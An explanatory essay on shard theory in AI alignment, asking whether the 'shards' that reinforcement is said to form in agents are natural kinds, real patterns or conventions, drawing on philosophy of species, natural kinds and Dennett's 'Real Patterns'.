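# Are shards real patterns or natural kinds?

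## What a shard is and why its boundaries are disputed

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started the programme in 2022. It studies how the rewards a learning system receives relate to the values it ends up with, in people as well as machines. Its central claim is that such a system usually acquires many separate influences on its decisions, each active in some situations and idle in others, rather than one overall goal. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. A person might have a shard for doughnuts and another for the company of a particular friend.

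Nobody has settled how to count shards. A liking for orange juice could be one shard, part of a larger shard for sweet drinks, or several smaller ones. The brain or network itself may determine the right answer, or the answer may depend on what someone wants to predict. Two terms from philosophical debates about similar cases help here. A natural kind is a category whose members belong together because of how the world is, regardless of anyone's interests. A real pattern is a regularity that lets someone describe or predict data more briefly than by listing them item by item.

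### Networks and rewards

A neural network is a large calculation that passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in an image, through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and sends one number to the next layer. In a game-playing network, the last layer produces a score for each possible move.

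A network's weights are its parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next once training is over. Its activations are the numbers its units produce, and these differ with every input. A shard in a network would be a lasting feature of the weights, and the activations would show whether it is active at a given moment. Researchers use "circuit" for a group of units and weights that together do some recognisable job.

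Training sets the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a reward signal rates the outcome, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely in similar circumstances. For example, a network might give a probability of 10 per cent to reaching for an object and 90 per cent to staying still. If it reaches and receives a reward of 1, a standard method called the policy gradient raises the score for reaching and lowers the score for staying still. The size of the change depends on the reward, the step size and how improbable the action was. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.45, and under the usual exponential formula for turning scores into probabilities, the chance of reaching rises from 10 to about 21 per cent. If the reward had been zero, the scores would not have changed. In a real network, the scores depend on many parameters,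 and the algorithm adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the scores.

No step in this procedure makes reward the agent's goal. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes this as one of two points that make the theory confusing at first: the trained agent repeats behaviour that earned reward in the past rather than working out what would earn the most reward now. On that reading, shards are cached behaviours.

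A reinforcement event is an occasion on which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. This strengthening can be crude. *Shard Theory*, David Udell's August 2022 overview of the programme, suggests that a brain could plausibly strengthen whatever computations ran during the last thirty seconds and were not already running just before. If the reward was food, this rule would strengthen the computations that found it, along with those that produced any twitch at the same time.

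### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner define a shard as a set of computations that influence decisions, activate in certain contexts and were formed by similar past reinforcement events. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, illustrates the idea with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, a reward circuit in the brain fires, and the thoughts that led to the moment, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, grow stronger.

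The theory's best-known example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby is born with a few genetically specified circuits, including one that issues reward when sugar touches its tongue. The connections in its cortex are nearly random. At some point, its flailing brings juice to its mouth. The sugar circuit fires and strengthens the computations that were active just before, which might include one that moved an arm towards a pouch-shaped object in the middle of the visual field. The result is little more than a reflex to grab a pouch when one is in front of the baby.

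Further rewards also strengthen the computations that lead up to the reflex. In Udell's example, if crying brings a lollipop close enough to see, the reaching computation takes over and leads to sugar, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Computations link into chains this way, and a chain responds to more situations than any single computation in it did.

Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what it will see and hear next. This needs no reward, because the next moment supplies the correct answer. Over time the baby develops a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that includes things out of sight. Part of that model comes to represent juice itself, and the juice computations can now respond to that part instead of a patch of colour. The baby can then turn round for a pouch it saw a minute ago.

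In the last stage, planning, Pope and Turner describe the juice-shard as bidding for plans in which the baby drinks juice. "Bidding" is a metaphor for a causal claim, that the active shard affects planning in ways that made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. It might, at an opportune moment, bring back a memory of drinking juice. The planner searches for routes to juice, so the shard need not. Other shards bid too, so the baby may waver between its bottle and an interesting adult. The theory gives little detail on how strong each bid is or how the bids combine into a single action. The whole story of the baby is an illustration, not a report of an experiment.

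Eventually, the juice-shard contains a grasping reflex, a habit of crying, a use of memory and an influence on plans. These have little in common as mechanisms. They count as one shard because juice rewards produced them all, so the definition of a shard depends heavily on history.

"Context" here means the inputs that a circuit receives, and the outside situation matters only through them. A juice pouch behind the baby's back does not activate the juice-shard if the baby has neither seen nor remembered it, but a vivid thought of juice in an empty room may well do so. Udell makes the firing of a computation conditional on "initiating cognitive inputs" and adds that no shard can respond to a concept that the network does not represent anywhere. The forum wiki's entry, *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, uses nearly the same words.

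On this reading of "context", a shard's context depends on where its circuit begins. Suppose the baby's brain has a detector for pouches. If the detector is part of the juice-shard, the shard's context is a pattern of light on the retina. If the detector is outside the shard, the context is a signal that a pouch is present. So nobody can use a shard's context to find its boundary without first deciding something about where that boundary is.

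### What the definition leaves open

Individuation means deciding what counts as one shard, rather than two shards or part of one. Pope and Turner's definition leaves this open, mainly because of the words "similar" and "computations".

A later exposition, *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, describes the grouping most explicitly. In its account, a shard is the set of computations that helped to steer towards the same or a similar type of reinforcement event. An agent that earns reward for picking things up, for example, will have a "pick up object" shard. But types of event can be defined broadly or narrowly. If two events are similar whenever the same reward circuit fires, juice and lollipops belong to a single sugar-shard, but if the object has to match as well, there are two shards. Still narrower types could separate apple juice from orange juice, or juice at home from juice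 at the nursery.

An informal proposal is to compare reinforcement events by how each changes the network's parameters, which has the advantage of not relying on the labels that people put on rewards. This requires a measure of distance between two sets of changes, and a cut-off for counting them as similar. Even then, event A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart, so somebody has to decide whether such a chain makes one group.

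Shards can also mix after they form. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives the example of a person who develops a desire to see apples, later comes to value art, and eventually buys paintings of apples. Both histories of reward shaped the computations behind these purchases. Those computations could belong to the apple-shard, the art-shard, both, or a new third shard, and the definition of a shard does not determine which.

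The word "computations" raises a different problem, because the multiplications and additions a network performs at the lowest level aren't grouped by shard. Udell says that shards are subcircuits of a network, and that they can either share feature detectors, the circuits that register whether some feature is present, or have their own. If a juice-shard and a milk-shard both use the same pouch detector, we could count it as part of both shards or of neither. Udell adds that typical shards are aggregates of smaller ones, or subshards, so the same choice arises for subshards.

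Published accounts disagree about what belongs to a shard even in a simple case. Suppose the baby kicks its left leg just before the juice arrives, and the reward strengthens the kick. On Pope and Turner's wording, the kick seems to qualify for the juice-shard, at least for a while, since it is a learned influence on behaviour that a juice reward produced. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* requires that the computations were useful in steering towards reward, so it excludes the kick. On this version, an agent contains learned computations that belong to no shard. Udell expects that strengthened twitches, if they survive, will be more like rote tics than full shards. The choice of definition determines whether shards make up everything that reinforcement leaves behind or only the part that was useful in steering towards reward.

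Lawrence Chan, a researcher sympathetic to the programme's ambitions, summarised the theory in nine theses in December 2022. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. Chan also doubted that shards were the right level of analysis. This was partly because Chan disagreed with other theses, such as the claim that choosing the right rewards can reliably shape an agent's final values, and partly because Chan was confused about how to find a shard in a network, or even in oneself. Chan recommended building a formal model, even a toy one, and looking for shards in small trained agents.

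Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, and gave this as his reason for turning to experiments on a small maze-solving network. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts that shards form in agents trained by reinforcement, but calls the definition very broad and finds it hard to derive non-obvious predictions from it. It also reports Turner's remark that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake. Little had changed by March 2026, when a forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, asked how the theory fares now that AI models write out their reasoning. The discussion begins from Chan's nine theses and offers no newer definition.

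All this shows that researchers lack a criterion for shard boundaries, but it does not rule one out. They may not have found the natural divisions yet, or there may be no divisions of the required kind to find.

### Kinds and boundaries

Arguments about whether shards are real often treat two questions as one. The first is whether "shard" names a natural kind, meaning that the things it covers share something that explains their behaviour and supports predictions about new cases. The second is whether an individual shard has a determinate boundary, so that any given component is definitely inside or outside it.

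Whether something has a precise boundary and whether it is a natural kind are separate questions. Surveyors can fix the boundary of a plot of land to the centimetre, yet plots of land are not a natural kind. Clouds are the opposite case. Meteorologists can explain how clouds form and what they do next, although there is no fact about which droplet is the last one in. One can also define a precisely bounded set inside a network, such as all the weights in the second layer that are larger than 0.3, but it would very likely be of no scientific interest.

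Shards could be real and still, like clouds, have no sharp edges. Pope has since suggested something similar, describing them as dense regions in a continuous distribution of possible internal agents, and such regions can thin out gradually. Chan's two complaints therefore need separate treatment. The doubt about the right level of analysis concerns the category itself. The lack of a procedure for finding shards concerns both the category and the boundaries of individual shards, because a procedure would have to recognise shards as a type and determine where each one ends.

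A strong realist answers yes to both questions. On this view, training produces real parts in a network, the network itself determines where one part ends and the next begins, and a good enough method would find those boundaries whatever its user wanted to know. A realist expects definite answers to questions such as how many neurons a shard contains, or whether a neuron can pass from one shard to another during training. The view has some support, since a given reward strengthened certain parameters and left others nearly unchanged, and that is a fact about the network, whoever studies it. Realism also makes the practical hopes for the theory easier to state, because it holds that there is a fact about which shards a system has. Udell, for example, hopes that an AI system could end up with a few shards of human value among many alien ones, and that those few would bargain on humanity's behalf.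 However, a realist still needs to derive the measure of similarity from the network and not from the person who examines it.

The real-pattern view does not require a single correct way to divide an agent's learned influences into shards. The right division, or carving, depends on what an inquirer wants to predict, explain or change, and on how much error they will accept. Even with those settled, a carving can be wrong. Someone who wants to predict which cup a thirsty toddler will take may do well enough with one shard for sweet drinks. Someone who wants to know what happens after juice alone stops being sweet will probably need a separate shard for juice. A carving that groups juice with the fear of dogs is likely to serve neither of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view about beliefs, using the brevity of a description to test whether a pattern is there. Nobody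 appears to have published a defence of the view for shards under that name, so it has to be assembled from remarks by shard theorists and from the philosophy of patterns and kinds. Its weakness is that it doesn't limit which purposes count, and if every carving serves some purpose, calling one right may mean little.

Conventionalists start from that last worry. They think a carving is a way of talking, like grouping stars into constellations, and that it can be handy or familiar but not correct. Chan lends this position some support by remarking that one can almost always cut an agent's behaviour into fragments that apply in particular situations, even when the agent is ideally rational and has a single goal. If so, we learn nothing about an agent from the mere fact that it can be described in terms of shards. Chan did not draw the conventionalist conclusion, and thought the contestable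 part of the theory was its claim that different shards care about different things. Conventionalists hold that even when two people with the same purpose and the same tolerance for error propose rival carvings, there is nothing for either of them to be mistaken about. To answer this, defenders of real patterns have to produce a case in which one of the two is mistaken.

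## Biological species and what a natural kind requires

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether biological species are natural kinds, and much of that argument applies to shards. Biologists often define a species by its history, as shard theorists define a shard, and they also disagree about where one species ends and another begins. Chemical elements are a useful contrast because they meet nearly every condition a realist could set for a natural kind.

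Every atom with four protons is beryllium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), one feature philosophers often expect of natural kinds is that no kind shades gradually into another. Elements meet this condition. For example, no element lies between chlorine, which has 17 protons, and argon, which has 18. Elements also support predictions. A chemist who knows that a sample is beryllium can infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin. Philosophers call a category projectible if it allows inferences like this one.

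The difference between a category and its cases matters for species too. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is one species, as a certain baby's juice-shard is one shard. According to *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, most biologists and philosophers think of a species as an individual, a single thing with a beginning and an end, rather than as a kind. One could likewise think of the baby's juice-shard as an individual whose parts are computations. This would not settle where its boundary lies, since people can disagree about whether the boundaries of individuals exist in nature or are drawn by the inquirer, just as they can about kinds.

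### Essences and ancestry

Essentialists set the strictest standard for natural kinds. Muhammad Ali Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) lists four conditions they often impose. All members of a kind, and nothing else, must have certain properties. The kind must have those properties necessarily, so that nothing could belong to it without them. The properties must be intrinsic, meaning they don't depend on relations to other things, and they must be part of the thing's microscopic structure. Electrons, which have a fixed mass, charge and spin, meet these conditions. For essentialists, natural kinds don't depend on anyone's interests, since an electron has its charge whether or not anyone cares about charge.

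Species fit this standard poorly. They do not each have a distinctive genetic sequence, and the genes and bodies of their members change over time. Members do share descent from common ancestors, but descent is a relation to other organisms, not a microscopic structure. Some essentialists therefore accept ancestry as the essence of a species and drop the last two conditions. Others keep the conditions and deny that species are natural kinds. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds*, reports that the essentialist T. E. Wilkerson proposed kinds much narrower than species, some of which might have only one member.

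None of these philosophers discusses shards, but a strict essentialist would have to reject them too. A grasping reflex and a habit of remembering juice have no distinctive structure in common, and shard theory is meant to cover both brains and artificial networks. An essentialist who accepts ancestry could be more open to shards, because they are also defined by their history, as computations produced by similar reinforcement events.

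However, ancestry does more to unite a species than reinforcement history does to unite a shard. Each fruit fly descends from earlier fruit flies, so flies form a lineage regardless of which ones an observer finds similar. The baby's reaching and crying instead belong together because juice rewards strengthened both, and an inquirer can define "juice reward" broadly or narrowly.

Khalidi distinguishes kinds whose members share one particular history from kinds whose members share only a type of history. Sedimentary rocks are of the second sort, because they formed in many unconnected places as particles settled and were later pressed into rock. Shards seem closer to sedimentary rocks than to species. A geologist can establish that a cliff is sedimentary, but how many layers it has depends partly on which differences count as separating one layer from the next.

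Shards in different networks can have a common ancestor in a more literal sense when developers copy a trained network and then train the two copies separately. The developers can match each parameter in one copy with its counterpart in the other, but this matching does not show which computations in either network make up a single shard.

### Can reward hold a cluster together?

From the late 1980s, the philosopher of science Richard Boyd developed a less strict account, in which natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Such a cluster is a group of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members need not have every property in the cluster, so a fruit fly that has lost a leg is still a fruit fly. For species, Boyd's list of mechanisms includes gene exchange between some populations, reproductive isolation from others, and shared selection pressures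 (quoted in Slater 2015, *Natural Kindness*). Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, wrote that Boyd's theory was becoming the received view in the philosophy of science, although they thought it neglected many kinds.

Boyd gave interests a role in his account of natural kinds. He held that a natural kind depends on a fit between the way a discipline classifies things and causal structures that exist independently of the discipline. Ecologists and geneticists may need different categories because they want to explain different things, but their categories must still fit those causal structures. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that the popular version of Boyd's theory differs from Boyd's own. Readers who know only the popular version may think the mechanism alone defines the kind.

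Strictly speaking, a shared reinforcement history cannot be the mechanism that holds a shard together, because the history is over and Boyd's account needs something that keeps the properties together. But the reinforcement may still be going on. As long as the baby keeps getting juice, each reward strengthens whatever led to it, and a habit that stops leading to juice loses this support. The habits can also support each other. Crying may bring a pouch within reach, which gives the baby another chance to grab it and be rewarded. Boyd allowed for clusters in which some properties favour the presence of others, so an agent that is still learning could fit the account fairly well.

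The fit is worse once training stops. Developers often freeze a network's parameters before they release it, and from then on the cluster lasts because nothing disturbs it, with no reward to maintain it. Slater raises a similar problem for groups of species. *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* do not interbreed, yet they look almost identical. Their common origin helps explain why they look alike, but Slater doubts that it counts as a mechanism that preserves the resemblance. Old traits can persist simply because nothing has changed them. If Slater is right, a shard in a frozen network may be stable without being homeostatic in Boyd's sense.

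Another objection, which Slater takes from the philosopher Carl Craver, is that people can lump kinds together or split them apart depending on which mechanism they choose. A single learning algorithm may handle every reward the agent receives, which would suggest one enormous shard. The circuit that responds to sugar suggests a sugar-shard, and that circuit together with the usual sight of a pouch suggests a juice-shard. All three candidates pick out real causes. On Boyd's account, sorting the mechanisms themselves into kinds would take further mechanisms, which would need sorting in turn.

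Turner remarks that the subshards of one shard mostly do not steer towards the same future. If so, they also can't be united by doing the same job, as the members of Khalidi's functional kinds are. Thermostats are a functional kind because they all do the same job, though some use a strip of two metals and others an electrical sensor. An observer who finds a juice-shard therefore can't infer that every part of it favours getting juice.

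Still, members of a species can differ greatly. Queen and worker ants differ in body and behavior, and critics have used such cases against Boyd's account. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* responds by using information theory to redefine what it means for properties to occur together. A similar approach might work for unlike subshards. A naturalist who finds a queen ant has reason to expect workers nearby, and a researcher who finds one subshard might likewise have reason to expect certain others. Researchers would have to test this by experiment, because a shared history does not guarantee it.

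### Stability without a mechanism

Slater proposes dropping the requirement of a mechanism. A mechanism matters to science because it makes a cluster reliable, and Slater argues that we should require reliability directly. A mechanism also does not guarantee reliability, since a thermostat with faulty wiring will not keep a room warm.

Slater calls the relevant kind of reliability cliquish stability. If five friends usually go out together, someone who sees three of them at a shopping centre can expect to find the other two, even if the group leaves a minute later. Similarly, a cluster of properties is cliquishly stable if having some of them makes it probable that a thing has most of the rest. Let F stand for having enough of the properties to count as a member, and F₁, F₂ and so on for having various smaller selections of them. The probability of F must be high given F₁, given F₂, and so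 on for many such selections. These probabilities must also stay high under a range of "what if" suppositions.

Suppose researchers list five habits they associate with a juice-shard, and count a toddler as having the cluster if it has at least four. They find 200 toddlers who reach for visible pouches and search for hidden ones, and 170 of these have the cluster, a probability of 85 per cent. This selection of habits passes if the researchers require 80 per cent and fails if they require 95. They would also have to test other selections and check that the results hold in new surroundings.

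Researchers choose the required probability, but they can be wrong about whether the cluster meets it, so conventionalists are wrong to say that nobody can be mistaken here. Suppose one researcher groups juice-seeking with a fear of dogs, and a colleague with the same purpose and standard disagrees. If toddlers who seek juice are no more likely than others to fear dogs, neither helps predict the other, and the colleague is right.

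Interests also affect which suppositions matter. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, about a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. This pattern may be an accident of who crossed from Siberia thousands of years ago, and different migrants might have brought type B. An emergency doctor can ignore that possibility because it doesn't affect any treatment the doctor could give now.

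The same goes for shards. A developer who wants to know how a finished network will behave in unfamiliar surroundings needs its clusters to survive the change. A researcher who wants to predict the outcome of a new training run has to consider what would have happened if training had begun from different random parameters, which the developer can ignore. A cluster may therefore be stable enough for the developer but not for the researcher.

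Slater lets a field of inquiry influence how many properties a cluster needs, how closely they must go together, how probable the inferences must be and which suppositions count. Slater admits that the account has some distinctly non-realist features. The account is also close to the real-pattern view of shards. On this account, shards would qualify as a kind for a given field if their general features go together reliably enough for that field's work. Researchers would have to show, for instance, that computations with similar reinforcement histories also tend to become active in similar contexts and to influence decisions in ways those histories help predict.

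### Categories that serve many inquirers

Strange purposes pose a problem for accounts of natural kinds that give weight to people's purposes. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, imagines people whose only aim is to pick out a group of three ceiling fans and a particular geranium. If natural kinds were simply the categories that best served people's aims, this group would be a natural kind for them. Restricting the aims to prediction and explanation helps, but scientists with unusual interests could still end up with unusual kinds.

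Franklin-Hall's solution is to define natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks, which are categories that work well both for actual scientists and for most of a range of possible inquirers whose scientific aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from theirs. Neurons, for example, contribute to many capacities in many animals, so scientists trying to explain different behaviours will still find the category useful. On this account, whether a category is a natural kind depends partly on inquirers' interests, but not on those of any single inquirer.

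Franklin-Hall also argues against full realism. Scientists' interests influence which categories they adopt, so if the true kinds are independent of those interests, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the categories to match the kinds. Realists often reply that successful predictions show the categories are right. But scientists with quite different interests could use different categories and predict what they care about equally well, so success alone does not show which categories match the mind-independent kinds.

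This challenge applies with some force to shards. Shard theorists wanted to understand how rewards produce values, and a division by reinforcement history suits that interest. To show that shards are a bottleneck, they would need evidence that the category also helps people with other questions, such as an engineer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour, or a neuroscientist who has no record of an animal's past rewards. There is little such evidence so far. Franklin-Hall uses the term "neutral kinds" for categories that serve either actual inquirers or some group of their neighbours, but not both, and shards might turn out to be neutral kinds.

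### The realist demand

The metaphysician Theodore Sider defends a much stronger realism. He holds that the world has joints, or divisions that exist independently of us, and that a good theory should follow them. Franklin-Hall reports that, for Sider, our languages, concepts and biology have no bearing on whether a category follows the joints. On his view, a theory could make only true statements and still be worse than a rival because its terms cut across the joints.

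Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, holds that a statement fails to be objective if it would change from true to false, or the reverse, under another suitable meaning that is at least as natural. For example, there is no objective answer to whether a cocktail made with apple liqueur is a martini. English speakers could use "martini" broadly or narrowly, the word would serve much the same purpose either way, and neither meaning matches a division in nature better than the other. By contrast, if Mars had exactly one atom of lithium, someone could define a word that covers all lithium except that atom, and say that Mars has none of it. The existence of lithium there would be no less objective, because the new word has a far less natural meaning than "lithium".

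Sider's test is stricter than asking whether someone can be mistaken once the purpose and the tolerated error are fixed. Suppose someone says that a pouch detector belongs to the baby's juice-shard. A "shard" might include every component that the rewarded computations rely on, or only the components that juice rewards changed. If these two meanings are equally natural, the statement is not objective by that test. A realist about shards has to show that one way of dividing the network is more natural than every rival, even if nobody has a use for it.

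Even so, some statements about shards can be objective under Sider's test. If the circuit for avoiding dogs lies outside the juice-shard on all the equally natural meanings, then it is objectively outside. Only statements on which those meanings disagree would not be objective. A person could accept Sider's standard, find no single best division of a network into shards, and still hold that some divisions are wrong.

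W. V. Quine's slogan "no entity without identity" sums up a separate argument for definite boundaries. On this view, we should believe in a sort of thing only if there is a standard for when we have one such thing and when we have two. Shards do not yet have such a standard, unlike sets, which are the same set when they have the same members.

An argument Gareth Evans gave in 1978 seems to make matters worse. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the juice-shard is identical to the sugar-shard. Then the sugar-shard has the property of being indeterminately identical to the juice-shard. The juice-shard lacks this property, because it is definitely identical to itself. Identical things have all the same properties, so the two shards are not identical, which contradicts the supposition that their identity was indeterminate.

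### Clouds, mountains and overlapping shards

The usual reply begins with ordinary objects. Suppose that 20 droplets at the edge of a cloud are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. Including or excluding each one gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, slightly different collections of droplets, any of which could equally well be the cloud. The philosopher Peter Unger called this the problem of the many in 1980. Either there are over a million clouds instead of one, or there are none, or we are wrong to demand a precise boundary. Mountains raise the same problem, and few people conclude from it that mountains don't exist.

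One popular solution places the vagueness in our words. We have never tied the word "cloud" to exactly one of those collections, and we don't need to. A statement about the cloud is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. It is then true that there is one cloud overhead, because each way of making the word precise selects one collection. It is neither true nor false that a particular droplet at the edge belongs to it. David Lewis argued in 1988 that Evans was attacking only the view that objects themselves are vague. On the view that the vagueness is in our words, if "the juice-shard" does not pick out exactly one thing, the argument about the two shards fails at the step that assigns a property to the thing it names.

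This is a good answer to the objection that shards cannot exist because their edges are unclear. Even if it were unclear whether 20 of a network's units belonged to the juice-shard, the units at its core still would. Quine's demand also looks too strong if it requires an answer in every case, since mountains would fail it too.

The cloud analogy allows for shards with fuzzy edges, but it doesn't help us count shards. The million collections of droplets overlap almost completely, which is a large part of why we can treat them as one cloud. A juice-shard and a sugar-shard may overlap much less. If the sugar-shard has 1,000 components and the juice-shard is 400 of them, they differ by far more than a few components at the edge. Deciding whether they are one shard or two is like deciding whether a ridge with two summits is one mountain or two.

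Accepting shards as a natural kind would not settle how many there are either. Shards have the best chance of qualifying under Slater's account, and they could qualify under Boyd's at least while rewards continue to shape the agent. Suppose researchers find the evidence these accounts require and establish that reinforcement produces computations with a reliable cluster of features. They could then use the general category "shard" to predict how agents learn, much as biologists use "species" to study evolution. They could still disagree about whether a certain agent has one shard for sweet drinks or separate shards for juice and milk.

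When biologists discovered that the fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* do not interbreed, they had reason to count them as two species. Slater points out that this did not stop them from also treating the whole genus *Drosophila* as a natural kind. Someone who studies how populations become isolated needs to distinguish the two species, but the genus may be enough for some questions about anatomy. Khalidi argues that classifications can cut across each other and all be real. A lobster larva belongs with adult lobsters when biologists classify by species, and with honeybee larvae when they classify by stage of life. Similarly, one researcher could group an agent's computations by the rewards that produced them and another by what they do now, and both groupings could follow real causal differences in the network.

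## Noisy bar codes and Dennett's test for a real pattern

Even if several ways of grouping an agent's computations are real, researchers need a way to recognise one that isn't. Daniel Dennett faced a similar problem with beliefs, which nobody can point to in a brain. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposed that beliefs are real because they belong to a pattern in what people do. He used pictures of dots to explain what makes a pattern real.

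Dennett describes six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white along each row, so every frame should show five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also added varying amounts of random noise. One frame is almost perfect. Two have 25 per cent noise, and the bars are still visible. The last has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter of dots.

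Dennett's test for a real pattern uses the length of a message. He did not want the reality of bar code to depend on whether people can see it, since that varies with their eyes and with how someone presents the data. If the same 900 dots appeared as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, the pattern would still be there, but hardly anyone would suspect it in the noisier frames, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten.

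### How many bits a pattern saves

To send a frame to someone who will reprint it exactly, you could send one bit per dot, 900 bits in all. This bit map works for any frame, however disorderly. Or you could send "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" and so on. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series will reproduce it.

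Dennett does not work out the lengths, but the calculation is short. Giving the position of one wrong dot among 900 takes about ten bits. Nine wrong dots cost about 90 bits, a large saving, but 90 wrong dots cost about 900, which saves nothing even though the bars would be obvious to the eye. A list of positions is a wasteful code, partly because the order of the list carries no information. If each dot independently has a probability p of being the wrong colour, the best code needs on average H(p) bits per dot, where

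H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This quantity is the binary entropy of the noise rate. At 10 per cent noise it is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469, so a frame takes about 422 bits.

| Noise rate | Bits per dot | Bits per frame | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 900 | 0 |

At 50 per cent noise, every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so knowing about the bars doesn't help. The pattern is gone, even though the program that printed the frame still contains the rule for bars.

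These figures assume that the receiver already knows what bar code is. Otherwise the sender has to explain it, and the explanation counts towards the total. Without this rule, anyone could cheat by naming a frame "F" and sending one letter. Dennett replies that a general system would need a name for every possible frame, and most of those names would be about as long as the bit map.

If explaining "bar code" takes 50 bits, using the pattern still shortens the full description of a 900-dot frame at 25 per cent noise. At 40 per cent it doesn't, because it saves only 26 bits before the explanation is counted. On a frame ten times as large, it would save 261 bits, and the explanation would still take only 50. A pattern can therefore be missed in a small sample. A few dozen choices by a toddler might not justify separate shards for juice and milk, even if a few thousand would.

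The test is limited in practice because no program can calculate the length of the shortest description for every possible string. Finding a short description shows that a pattern exists, but failing to find one proves little. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore uses total description length, which people can calculate for particular models. It is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data once the model is known.

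Gładziejewski compares three models of the string 0110111001101110 by taking each model's length in bits and adding one bit for each digit it gets wrong. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits, if we ignore the instruction to repeat, and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string takes 16. The second model has the lowest total of the three, but it isn't the best possible description by the same scoring, because the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, and a model that says so takes 8 bits and makes no errors.

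### Gliders and the three stances

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, which update together at each tick. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. A row of three on cells, with no others nearby, turns into a column of three and back again for ever. The glider, a group of five on cells, changes shape at each tick and returns to its original shape after four, one cell further along a diagonal.

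Cells only switch on and off, so nothing moves at their level, but it is very useful to think of a glider as one thing that travels. To predict its position after 400 ticks, you can divide by four and move it 100 cells. Someone who refused to recognise gliders would have to apply the rule to every cell 400 times, which takes 16 million steps on a 200 by 200 grid. The shortcut can give the wrong answer, because stray cells may hit the glider and destroy it.

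In the Game of Life, the starting position and the rule determine everything that will happen on the grid, so together they already give a very short description of its history. Thinking in terms of gliders therefore does more to reduce the work of predicting the grid than to shorten its description. Work saved and description length are different measures of a pattern's worth, and they can give different results.

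The work saved can be enormous. Others had shown that gliders and similar objects could in principle form a general-purpose computer. By one estimate, a version that could also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would take a screen three kilometres across to display. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself. An observer could calculate the state of each cell, work out what the program will do next, or just consider what a good player would do in White's position.

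These three methods correspond to what Dennett calls the physical, design and intentional stances. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the pseudonymous blogger jbkjr (2021) illustrates them with a housekeeping robot. From the physical stance, one predicts the robot's movements from its gears and other parts. From the design stance, one assumes that its processor and software work as their makers intended. From the intentional stance, one treats the robot as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People take this stance toward one another all the time, as when they easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him. Trying to predict this by tracing light from the brick to his eyes and signals from there to his muscles would be hopeless.

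Shard theorists take the intentional stance towards one part of an agent when they describe a juice-shard as bidding for plans, and the design stance when they describe it as a set of computations that certain inputs trigger.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to jbkjr that the intentional stance alone cannot support arguments about AI risk. Those arguments concern what a system will do in situations unlike any that people have observed. Shah asked why beliefs and goals that have predicted a system's behaviour so far should continue to predict it. He thought an answer would need something else, such as details of how the system works inside. jbkjr agreed that extra assumptions were necessary, but kept the intentional stance as an account of what we mean by an agent. Shah's question is equally hard for anyone who divides an agent into shards based on its past behaviour.

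### What observers choose

Observers choose how much error to tolerate. Someone who wants a perfect copy of a noisy frame must send every exception. Someone else may care only that the frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise, and so count Dennett's two frames at that level as the same. A third person may ignore the noise and call the frame bar code. Observers also weigh accuracy against the effort of using a description, but they don't choose whether a description fits the data as closely as they require.

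Dennett makes the point with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting rich, and that Brown works much harder for each prediction.

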